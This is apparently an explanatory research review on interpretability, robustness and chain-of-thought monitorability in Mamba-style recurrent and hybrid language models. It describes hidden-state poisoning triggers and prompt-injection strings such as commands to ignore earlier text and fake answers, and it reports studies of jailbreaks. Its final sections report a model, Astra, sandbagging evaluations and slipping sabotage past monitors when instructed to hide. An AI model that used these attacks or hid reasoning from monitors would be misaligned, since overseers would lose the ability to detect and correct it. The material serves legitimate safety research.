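| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 |
| Standard relevance propagation | 0.82 | 5.31 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 |

The correction for the state update mattered most. In a separate comparison on film reviews, leaving it out lowered the score from 1.98 to 0.58, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it only to 1.72 or 1.94.

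This correction treats the decay factors as constants, so it assigns no relevance to a token that only erases, like the second token in the one-number example. The good results suggest that this rarely matters in short reviews and biographies. It could matter more in long texts, where the model has to discard much of what it reads.

MambaLRP can also show whether a model based a correct answer on the relevant part of its input or on irrelevant text, which an accuracy test can't. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey in a long stretch of filler and asked an instruction-tuned Mamba-2.8B to find it. MambaLRP identified the passkey's tokens as the most relevant to the model's answer.

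### What is known about large hybrids?

The models in these studies are small. The circuit studies used Mamba models with 130 and 370 million parameters, and the editing and relevance studies used models with up to 2.8 billion. The largest model was the 7-billion-parameter RWKV model in the steering tests, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters. None of these language models contained attention layers, so the studies also provide little evidence about how recurrent and attention layers interact.

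*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, from August 2026, examines 12 much larger models, all public hybrids with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H. A massive activation is a number in a residual-stream vector that is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In transformers, massive activations appear at a few tokens, often including the first, and persist through most of the layers. The same tokens tend to be attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

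In hybrids, these very large numbers peak just before each full attention layer. In one case the researchers traced, in a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet hybrid, layer 11 wrote a very large number into one token's vector. In layer 12, an attention layer, later tokens attended heavily to that token, and the layer then added a number of opposite sign that mostly cancelled the first. When the researchers trained small hybrids with a single attention layer at different depths, the peak moved with that layer.

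Values shrink less between peaks in models with more attention layers. In 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet hybrids, the layers between peaks kept about 18% of the peak value when one layer in 12 used attention, and 78% when one in three did.

The peaks matter for performance. In six Gated DeltaNet hybrids with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers set the four largest numbers in the first token's vector to zero before each attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. On the hardest test of finding an item hidden in a text, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 4.3%, but on a common-sense test it fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%. Zeroing four random numbers instead, which the researchers tried in two of the models, had almost no effect.

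Anyone applying residual-stream tools to a hybrid should take these peaks into account. The scale of the first token's vector can change sharply from one layer to the next, so a sparse autoencoder trained just before an attention layer receives quite different input from one trained just after it. An experiment that accidentally overwrites one of the large values could damage retrieval for reasons unrelated to the feature under study.

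Attention maps are also less informative in hybrids. In Kimi K3, they cover only 24 of the 93 layers that move information between tokens. A recurrent layer may already have carried a name from one sentence into the next, so an attention map that points to the second sentence doesn't show where the name came from. A researcher would have to block both the attention and recurrent routes to cut the connection between two tokens.

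K3's Attention Residuals replace the single running sum with several, which also complicates residual-stream tools. The logit lens assumes that later layers only add to the current vector, which isn't true in K3. Steering now requires choosing which sum to add a vector to, because the vector reaches later layers with varying weights.

Mixture-of-experts layers, which many large transformers also have, add another complication. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety (Barez, Wu et al., November 2026), points out that patching one value can change which experts the later layers select. If the answer then changes, it's hard to tell whether the patched value or the different experts caused it.

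According to the survey, researchers have adapted steering, the tuned lens, model editing and circuit analysis to state-space models "with varying success". It cites several of the small-model studies from 2024 as evidence. Barez and colleagues list three open questions about recurrent models: how the state stores and updates information, whether it holds more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, and how to trace causes through a series of state updates.

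Koren and colleagues found that small Mamba models use hashing, a form of overlapping storage. Yarden and colleagues traced the cause of a retrieval failure in Mamba-2 by changing its step sizes. Transformers have no step sizes, so this experiment used a feature specific to recurrent layers rather than adapting a transformer method. Researchers could run similar experiments on large hybrids by changing the decay factors and write strengths in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention.

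## Are these models less reliable or easier to disrupt?

Once a recurrent layer overwrites information, no later token can recover it, whereas a KV cache still holds every earlier token. A pure recurrent model should therefore be worse than a transformer at following an instruction from the start of a long conversation and at recalling facts from early in a document. The phone-book tests confirmed the weakness in recall. A recurrent model may also be easier to attack, because someone who can add a line to a web page or a job application might be able to erase what the model read before that line.

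The prediction for hybrids is less clear. Their attention layers keep earlier keys and values intact in a cache, but compute queries from vectors that the recurrent layers helped produce. A damaged recurrent state could therefore make the attention layers worse at finding information in the cache.

### How a short text can clear a state

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tests this kind of attack. The attacker inserts a short string, called a trigger, to make the model lose the text before it. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, a trigger doesn't have to give the model a new task.

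Suppose every token in the trigger multiplies the state by a factor of at most ρ, which is below 1. After L tokens, the old state h has shrunk to at most ρᴸ times its original size. If the last token writes something of size m, the new content outweighs the old once

L > ln(‖h‖/m) / ln(1/ρ)

If the old state is 100 times as large as the new input, the attacker needs seven tokens when ρ is 0.5 and 459 when ρ is 0.99. The same argument applies to Mamba-2, where a single decay factor clears a whole head, but the attacker has to affect many heads at once.

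The formula applies to ordinary text too, since any decaying state eventually loses old content. An attack is practical only if a short string causes strong decay in the places that hold the information. Le Mercier and colleagues first built six-token triggers, picking each token as the best of 1,000 random candidates. After the best trigger, the state in Mamba's first layer, one of 64, pointed in nearly the same direction whether or not the model had read a document beforehand. When they optimised triggers further on this measure, most of the resulting triggers harmed the model's answers less than ordinary English phrases did.

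### What the triggers did to small models

Le Mercier and colleagues measured the damage with RoBench-25, a benchmark they built from 120 abstracts of recent machine-learning papers. The model reads one abstract, then a trigger, then up to six unrelated abstracts, and answers two true-or-false questions about the first one. A score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and 1 means every answer is right.

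The seven standard triggers imitate phrases from known prompt injections, such as fake system messages and answers. The table shows the results for prompts with six unrelated abstracts and, just before the questions, a reminder to focus on the first abstract. Pythia and SmolLM3 are transformers, and Jamba and Nemotron are hybrids.

| Model | No trigger | Average with a trigger | Lowest with a trigger |
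|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.275 | 0.165 | 0.083 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.058 | 0.086 | 0.000 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, 52 billion | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30 billion | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683 |

Without the reminder, the triggers lowered Mamba's score by 62% on average, but its accuracy fell only from about 62% to 55%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Across all versions of the prompt, five of the seven triggers still lowered accuracy significantly, by 5 to 8 percentage points.

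In one test, Mamba's score fell by 7.5 points when a fake answer claimed that the earlier text was gone, but it still fell by 5.4 points when the fake answer claimed that the text was safely stored. So most of the drop comes from the format of the fake answer, and Mamba doesn't seem to be following a command to forget.

Mamba-2 withstood the standard triggers better, so the researchers had another language model propose new ones based on earlier results. Of 95 triggers, 37 brought Mamba-2's score to zero. However, Mamba-2 answered only 56% of the questions correctly without an attack, so its score did not have to drop far to reach zero. Each trigger's score comes from only 240 answers, so chance could easily shift accuracy by 3 points.

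The comparison with transformers is weaker evidence than the result for Mamba itself. Pythia is a good match for Mamba in size and training data, but its accuracy was already close to chance and could hardly fall further. SmolLM3 is much more capable and was trained to follow instructions, so the test may be too easy for it to reveal a small loss. Le Mercier and colleagues say they know of no comparable Mamba model with such training. Larger Mamba models exist, including the 7.3-billion-parameter Codestral Mamba that Yarden and colleagues used, and testing one would have helped.

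### Do hybrids resist the attack?

None of the seven standard triggers had a noticeable effect on Jamba, although it has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. Nemotron was also stable except under one trigger, which lowered its accuracy from about 95% to 84%. The same trigger had no significant effect on Mamba, so tests on a pure recurrent model may not show which text will disrupt a hybrid.

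The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that Jamba collapses under some triggers. This result comes from a trigger containing the special marker that ends a document in training data. The trigger reduced the scores of both Jamba and Pythia, a pure transformer, to zero, but didn't affect Nemotron. It makes sense for models trained on many documents joined end to end to disregard whatever comes before such a marker. Le Mercier and colleagues say that this failure probably isn't specific to recurrent models.

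These results are encouraging for larger hybrids, but they cover only an easy case. The prompts were under about 2,000 tokens, and each question specified what to look up. Attention might help less with a standing rule, such as "never send this file to anyone", because the later text may not prompt the model to look for it. The study also didn't include Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.

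### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source gives the model a new task. Le Mercier and colleagues compared Jamba with two Llama transformers on an existing benchmark for such attacks, using three text-classification tasks. They put different kinds of text before the injected task and measured the attack's success on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Text before the injected task | Jamba, 52 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion |
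|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| An escape character, such as a line break | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| A command to ignore what came before | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| A fake answer to the original task | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

Jamba was the most vulnerable in every row, and the combined text increased the attack's success by half. But the table doesn't show a weakness specific to SSMs as clearly as Le Mercier and colleagues claim, because the fake answer raised success by about the same proportion in the 70-billion-parameter Llama (46%) as in Jamba (45%). Jamba's developers also used different data and safety training, and either could explain why it follows injected tasks more readily. To show that the recurrent layers are responsible, researchers would need to test a transformer trained like Jamba, or restore Jamba's states after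 the attack and check whether it then resists.

Transformers have no built-in protection against these attacks either. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that attention doesn't distinguish instructions from data. A recurrent update doesn't either, so both designs depend on training and outside safeguards to keep the two apart.

### Detecting poisoned text

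Le Mercier and colleagues also looked for signs of poisoning inside Mamba. They measured the size of each layer's output vector just after the trigger and report that, in layer 29, it had a correlation of −0.97 with the benchmark score.

This correlation probably depends on a bug they describe in an appendix. Under one trigger, their program cut off the first letter of every answer and counted them all as wrong. Fixing the bug raised Mamba's accuracy for that trigger from 0 to about 60%, nearly its normal level. The same trigger produced the largest output vector. With the corrected scores from the table above, the correlation is only about −0.1. Setting that trigger's score back to zero returns it to −0.97. Excluding that trigger gives −0.94, so the signal may still work for the other six.

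There is better evidence that layer 29 matters. When the researchers searched for triggers that enlarged the layer's output vector, the best one lowered Mamba's score from 0.275 to 0.117. Only one of the seven standard triggers lowered the score more.

In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) turned such signals into a detector. It runs a document through Mamba before the main model reads it, summarises the output vectors for each token, and uses decision trees to label the token as harmless or malicious. They tested it on 2,483 CVs, into which they inserted 15 malicious phrases and 15 harmless ones with a similar structure. The detector's F1 score, which falls with missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.3% for whole documents, and 91.6% when the phrases were unlike those in training.

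The detector processes about 1,000 tokens per second, so a typical CV takes just over a second and a million-token input would take about 16 minutes. It isn't clear whether the detector picks up damage to the state or only recognises the wording of the phrases. Recognising the wording would still be useful, but it would provide little evidence about recurrent memory. At least one of the malicious phrases also has the format that caused the bug, so that phrase may never have harmed Mamba's recall.

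### How long does an early instruction last?

The evidence on this question is indirect. RoBench-25 includes versions with a warning at the start of the prompt to ignore any attempt to make the model forget. Under attack, Mamba's average score was 0.09 with no extra instruction, 0.12 with the early warning and 0.17 with a reminder late in the prompt. This fits the idea that a recurrent model benefits when important instructions are repeated. But the model had not been trained to follow instructions, and the early warning lowered its score when there was no attack.

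A model might also retain a rule from the beginning of a conversation but fail to apply it in time. Something similar happened in the phone-book tests by Yarden and colleagues, where the match with the question reached some layers too late for them to store the number.

It is also unclear whether these models lose instructions faster than other text. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) reports that earlier studies had established when Mamba's state loses information, but not what kind of information it loses.

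Olmo Hybrid and the transformer Olmo 3 show no consistent difference in how well they follow instructions. After the final training stage, Merrill and colleagues measured 80.5% for the hybrid and 82.0% for the transformer on IFEval, which checks simple requirements such as a word limit. On IFBench, a harder test of the same kind, the hybrid scored 33.3% and the transformer 29.3%. Neither test measures how long a model keeps following an instruction. Measuring that would require giving a pair of models like these the same instruction at the start, then checking whether they still follow it as more and more text is added.

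### Invented facts

A language model can invent claims that contradict the text it is given or that are false about the world. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers, recurrent models and hybrids on 20 tasks that cover both kinds of error. Overall, neither transformers nor the alternatives made more of these errors.

Falcon Mamba and the transformer Falcon differed widely on two tasks. On PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, Falcon Mamba answered 0.7% of the questions correctly and Falcon 17.5%. On MemoTrap, which asks for an unusual ending to a well-known proverb, Falcon Mamba scored 58.8 and Falcon 38.9. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models store fewer rare facts in their parameters and rely more on the prompt.

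This explanation is doubtful for PopQA. Falcon Mamba had a higher average score than Falcon across all the tasks that ask for facts without a source text, so its near-zero score on PopQA, one of those tasks, may reflect the format of its answers. The two models also had different training data. Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 are much more closely matched, and the hybrid scored 21.0% on PopQA while the transformer scored 20.7%.

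Huang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They replaced a quarter or half of the attention layers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with Mamba layers. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to random values. They trained the Mamba layers and the reset layers on the same text, then trained each whole model to follow instructions. In the table, "faithful" means that the answer agrees with the text in the prompt, and "factual" means that it is true. Higher scores are better.

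| New layers | Faithful, before instruction training | Faithful, after | Factual, before | Factual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter, attention | 31.4 | 35.7 | 43.2 | 44.0 |
| A quarter, Mamba | 35.7 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Half, attention | 30.3 | 34.8 | 39.0 | 40.6 |
| Half, Mamba | 34.3 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 39.6 |

Before instruction training, the models with Mamba layers were about 4 points more faithful. Training removed that difference, and afterwards they were 1 to 1.5 points less factual. All the models scored below the original Llama, which was trained on far more text, so replacing layers without enough retraining did more harm than the choice of layer. The experiment gives little reason to expect hybrids to invent more facts, but it can't show whether pure recurrent models would.

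### Refusals

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often a transformer and a recurrent or hybrid model refuse harmful requests after the same safety training. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would suit one, but Merrill and colleagues say they haven't yet looked at safety.

One transformer and one hybrid wouldn't be enough for such a test. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 transformers with a billion parameters each to refuse harmful requests. They then tested the models with about 3,200 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around that training. The same jailbreaks tended to work on two models that came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.81 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same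 data. Changing the data as well lowered it slightly, to 0.78.

A hybrid and a transformer would fail on somewhat different jailbreaks even if the architecture made no difference. Their overall failure rate also varies for reasons unrelated to architecture. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of this variation to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the order of the later training examples. A fair comparison would need several training runs of each design. It would also need suitable numerical settings, because rounding errors in a low-precision state can change a hybrid's answers.

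### Memorised training data

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, which can expose private or copyrighted text. Researchers usually test this by giving the model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest exactly. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses beginnings of 16, 32 or 50 tokens and counts the passage as memorised if the model reproduces an equal number of the tokens that follow. It covers only transformers, and there seems to be no controlled comparison with recurrent models.

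The fixed-size state doesn't imply that recurrent models memorise less. They store passages from the training data in their parameters, and the state can easily hold a 50-token prompt. The proverb test doesn't show whether they memorise less either, since a model can know the usual ending and still write the one it was asked for. Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B would be good candidates for a direct test because they share a training dataset.

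### Can forgetting be useful?

A recurrent model's state can lose hostile instructions as well as legitimate ones. If an agent reads a web page containing an instruction to send a file to a stranger, a transformer keeps that text in its cache and can attend to it thousands of tokens later, while in a pure recurrent model the text may fade before the agent acts on it. But attackers can repeat the instruction, and the legitimate instructions from before the web page will have had even longer to fade.

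Forgetting might also protect privacy. If someone steals a pure recurrent model's state after a very long conversation, they can't reconstruct the whole text, because the state has too few bits to hold it. But a slowly decaying head may still have preserved a particular password.

Hybrids lose most of these advantages because their attention layers still hold entries for all of the input, including the hostile web page and the password. Those entries are also why hybrids resist poisoning.

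## Does the recurrent state let a model reason out of sight?

Reasoning models work through a problem in readable text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Safety researchers read this text for signs that a model is about to cheat, deceive its users or do something nobody authorised. A recurrent state also carries intermediate results from token to token, but as an array of numbers that people can't read. If a model could do its long reasoning in that state, the written text would be a poor guide to what it was doing.

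### Why safety researchers read the chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring models' chains of thought. An automated system, often a second language model, reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, and the developer can then block the action or examine it more closely. Models often state their intentions openly. Researchers have found lines such as "Let's hack" and, after a prompt injection, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Developers usually reward reasoning models only for the final result, so this training doesn't directly penalise bad intentions stated in the chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that can read the chain of thought do better than those that see only a model's actions, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor.

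Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to think out loud from its need to do so. The propensity could weaken with further training, or if the model detects that someone is reading its reasoning. Need is a stronger basis for monitoring because even a deceptive model would have to think out loud.

A transformer has to write out long calculations because of how information moves through it. In a model with 60 layers, layer 21 can use what layer 20 computed for the current token and all earlier ones, but what layer 60 computes can get back to layer 1 only through the token the model outputs. If a calculation takes 1,000 dependent steps and each layer can do one, it has to pass through the text at least 16 times. Because models learn to write from human text, people can by default understand what they write in these steps.

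Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this argument. A model could leave out the incriminating part of its reasoning if that part takes few steps, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning. The argument also depends on the architecture. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* describes a move from transformers to architectures that reason internally as "probably most worrying" among the threats to monitoring, so it matters whether state-space models are among those architectures.

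### Three kinds of recurrence

Researchers use the word "recurrent" for three designs that have very different consequences for monitoring.

| Kind | What the model carries forward | Where it goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence over tokens | A layer's state | To the same layer at the next token | Mamba, Gated DeltaNet |
| Recurrent depth | The output of a block of layers | Back into the same block, for the same token | Looped transformers |
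| Latent chain of thought | The final layer's vector | To the first layer at the next step, in place of a token | COCONUT |

In a Mamba model, a result from layer 20 can pass to layer 20 at the next token. From there it can move to higher layers or to the same layer at later tokens, but it can never move to lower layers.

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token. If it runs 30 layers twice, it does as many steps as an ordinary 60-layer transformer with half as many layer parameters. It still has to output a token after the last pass.

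A latent chain of thought removes that requirement. COCONUT, a 2024 method from Meta, feeds the vector from the last layer back into the first instead of turning it into a word. The model can go through all its layers repeatedly and write nothing until it has finished.

### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) gave researchers a way to calculate how far a model can reason without chain of thought. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of dependent computing steps between two points that people can read, such as two written tokens.

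The three Google DeepMind researchers count steps in a circuit of simple gates. Counting layers would be simpler, but a normalisation step might be a layer of its own or part of another one, and an attention layer does more in sequence than a plain matrix multiplication. A gate takes one or two numbers and does one operation, such as adding or multiplying them. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the gates can form four sums at once, then two, then one. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

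Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a table with the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit, so all published figures are upper bounds. The hand-calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 steps at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion.

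The paper also gives general bounds on depth for a model with L layers, T tokens and vectors of D numbers. In these bounds, O means the depth grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Latent chain of thought with K steps | O(LK(log T + log D)) |

The log D term comes from matrix multiplications, which add up D numbers, and the log T term comes from attention, which adds up values from T tokens. A transformer does both once per layer. In a recurrent network, a path can go up to the next layer or sideways to the next token, but never down, so it takes at most L steps up and T steps sideways. Attention also moves information between tokens, but each move goes up a layer, so a path can make at most L of them.

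For 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 2²⁰ tokens (about a million), the transformer's bound is 60 × (20 + 12) = 1,920, ignoring constant factors. The recurrent network's bound is (60 + 1,048,576) × 12, or about 12.6 million, more than 6,000 times as large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers "may want to avoid recurrent architectures" for this reason.

If that advice applied to Mamba, it would also apply to most of the large hybrids released in 2026. But the second bound covers recurrent networks in general, including those with nonlinear updates, such as LSTMs.

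### Why a linear update adds little depth

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) reach a much lower figure for Mamba in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Their paper, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a slightly modified version of DeepMind's definition, which is based on the shallowest equivalent circuit. Although Mamba generates text one token at a time, the parallel scan provides an equivalent circuit that merges a million updates in 20 rounds.

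By a rough count, merging two updates in Mamba takes one multiplication and one addition, so 20 rounds of merging take about 40 steps per layer, compared with about two million if the circuit goes token by token. In a delta-rule layer, merging requires multiplying matrices. For 128 × 128 matrices, each entry takes one multiplication and seven rounds of addition, so 20 rounds of merging take about 160 steps. Sheffield and colleagues likewise describe the increase for DeltaNet as slightly worse than Mamba's.

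The layer gives the same result whether it is computed token by token or as a shallow circuit, so running it token by token can't give the model any reasoning ability that the shallow circuit lacks. Counting the circuit's steps is therefore valid even though nobody runs it.

Planning requires using one result to decide what to compute next. A chess player considers a move, judges the resulting position, and uses that judgement to decide which line to examine next. In a linear recurrent layer, the multiplier and the addition for a token can't depend on the layer's own state, so a judgement stored in that state can't determine the layer's next operation. It can only affect the operations of higher layers, and the model has a fixed number of those. A delta-rule layer subtracts what its state returns for a key, but this subtraction is linear in the state, so it can be merged with the other updates.

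The theorems on state tracking support the same conclusion, since Mamba can't solve any class of problems that transformers can't. But some delta-rule layers can internally track cup swaps that a transformer would have to write out. Hybrids that allow negative eigenvalues, such as Olmo Hybrid, may therefore need less text for some tasks. Most of the text they leave out is bookkeeping, while monitors mainly look for plans and intentions. Still, a monitor would have less to check if an agent kept track of which files it had changed without writing that down.

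### Nonlinear recurrence and test-time training

An LSTM's nonlinear updates can't in general be merged into fewer steps, so DeepMind's bound keeps growing with the length of the text. In principle, a large model of this kind could do a million steps of computation, each depending on the one before, while writing something harmless.

Nonlinear updates remove the guarantee of low depth, but a trained model may not use the extra serial steps they allow. In their experiments, Danieli and colleagues needed only three rounds of linear approximation to compute the states of large nonlinear networks. Under Redwood's rules, a circuit can differ from the model as long as the differences don't materially change the output. If three rounds, each a parallel scan, reproduce what a nonlinear network does, the network is probably shallow by that standard too.

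Test-time training is harder to classify. A model that uses it adjusts some of its weights by gradient descent while it processes a text. The delta rule does this with one gradient step per token, and because its gradient is linear in the weights, successive steps can be combined into one. If the weights belong to a network with several layers, the gradient is nonlinear in them, and the steps can no longer be combined this way.

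Changing weights can also carry information from later layers to earlier ones. The gradient depends on the last layer's output, and the update can change the first layer, so the model can start processing the next token with information that took a full pass to compute. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count these updates towards opaque serial depth. They are open to an exception for the simplest version, called dynamic evaluation, in which the model continues training on next-token prediction using the text it is processing. That model's original training did not reward it for using the updates to store its reasoning.

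Sheffield and colleagues worry most about methods like TTT-E2E (2025), which train the model through its own weight updates. Training then directly rewards the model for storing whatever will be useful later, in a form nobody can read. They still consider this less worrying than a latent chain of thought, unless the updates are very frequent.

### Depth in actual models

Redwood's version of the measure has stricter rules for which points in a computation count as readable. A token counts if the model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material at that point, and the developers haven't added symbols without such a meaning or altered the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify a token, even if it makes the chain of thought hard to follow. A developer can therefore calculate the depth before training starts.

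The gates are also more powerful. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so the bounds are lower. For Gemma 3 1B, the bound is 1,954 steps instead of 4,490. Only bounds calculated with the same method are comparable.

For a transformer with L layers, width d and S tokens, the paper gives an approximate formula, in which the half-brackets mean rounding up:

depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

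With the same 60 layers, width of 4,096 and 2²⁰ tokens, this gives

60 × (4 × 12 + 20 + 17) = 60 × 85 = 5,100

The number of layers matters far more than anything else. The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,100 |
| 2¹⁰ tokens (about a thousand) instead of 2²⁰ | 4,500 |
| Twice the width | 5,340 |
| All layers run twice per token | 10,200 |
| 1,000 written reasoning tokens | 5,100 |
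| 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 5,100,000 |

Written reasoning doesn't add to the depth of sequential computation a model can do out of sight, because that depth is counted afresh from each readable token. A latent chain of thought produces no readable tokens, so 1,000 steps make the hidden computation 1,000 times as deep as one step would.

Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-weight model that writes out its reasoning has a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. If that continues and training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will double every three to four years.

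Kimi K3 stands out because its Kimi Delta Attention layers add more depth than ordinary attention layers do. Sheffield and colleagues call this "somewhat concerning", but probably less so than if Moonshot AI had reached the same depth by stacking more layers. The limits of linear updates support this comparison, since the extra steps in K3's recurrent layers only merge updates, whereas an additional layer can use the result to determine what to compute next.

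DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has an unusually high figure, but Redwood attributes it to its own definition. Each of the model's 61 layers has two operations that repeatedly rescale a table of 16 numbers, and each operation adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. These steps have no learned parameters, so they can't contain any reasoning worth worrying about. That argument doesn't apply to K3's recurrent layers, which have learned parameters and carry much of the information between tokens. Sheffield and colleagues would like a measure that accounts for how much computation happens along each path.

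### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 a different kind of recurrence, recurrent depth, became a public controversy. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the controversy began when the technology publication The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had used the technique in its new model, Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and co-author of the Redwood paper, wrote that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

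Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that the model used recurrence. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and Greenblatt were both co-authors on the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to consider how a new architecture would affect monitoring and to document their decision.

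Pachocki's figure rules out the worst case, in which a model reasons for thousands of steps without writing anything down. It also seems to rule out a variant of the looped transformer that shares one KV cache between rounds. In that variant, the first round at a new token can read what the last round computed at the previous token, so depth grows with every token, much as in a latent chain of thought.

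The figure is less reassuring about a moderate increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the rate Sheffield and colleagues project for ordinary transformers, even a doubling would take three to four years. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

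OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and reported that it was harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

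These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide. OpenAI saw no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text, and concludes that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if those flags came partly from reading the chain of thought, Astra's lower monitorability could explain some of the difference.

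Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the decline is due to the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues say that the cause is unclear but that greater depth could be a significant part of it. Kahn reports that Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave both explanations some support. Some architectural changes improved models' reasoning without a chain of thought, and so did lower perplexity after pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies two more causes, flawed rewards and graders that accidentally see the chain of thought.

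None of this is evidence about state-space models, because a model can have recurrent depth or recurrence over tokens without having the other. It isn't publicly known whether Astra also contains state-space layers.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that lowering perplexity consistently increases what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Hybrids often reach a lower perplexity than transformers trained on the same data, so they may be able to do slightly more without written reasoning. The same would be true of a transformer trained on more text, so the effect would not be specific to the recurrent state.

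### Capacity and behaviour

Opaque serial depth limits how much a model could do between readable points, but doesn't measure how much it does. A developer can train a model to work out steps internally instead of writing them, which makes the chain of thought shorter and less informative without changing the depth.

A model can also be easier to read than its design suggests. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a Google model that writes a whole block of tokens at once and refines it in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, the model passes on its draft and a set of vectors that people can't read directly. Treating the vectors as unreadable gives a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model it is based on. But the model performed just as well when the researchers restricted each vector to its most likely tokens,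 which were usually guesses at nearby words in the final text. Treating the rounds as readable reduces the depth to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

Engels and colleagues then checked how well a monitor could draw conclusions from what each model wrote. It worked about equally well on both, even though one model's design has a very high theoretical depth. They caution that the result depends on details of that model and that heavy reinforcement learning could change it.

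Training can also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that explicitly training models for a monitorable chain of thought improved monitorability, including in models where it had deteriorated. It is uncertain how well the gains would hold up under further training or against a model that tries to evade its monitor.

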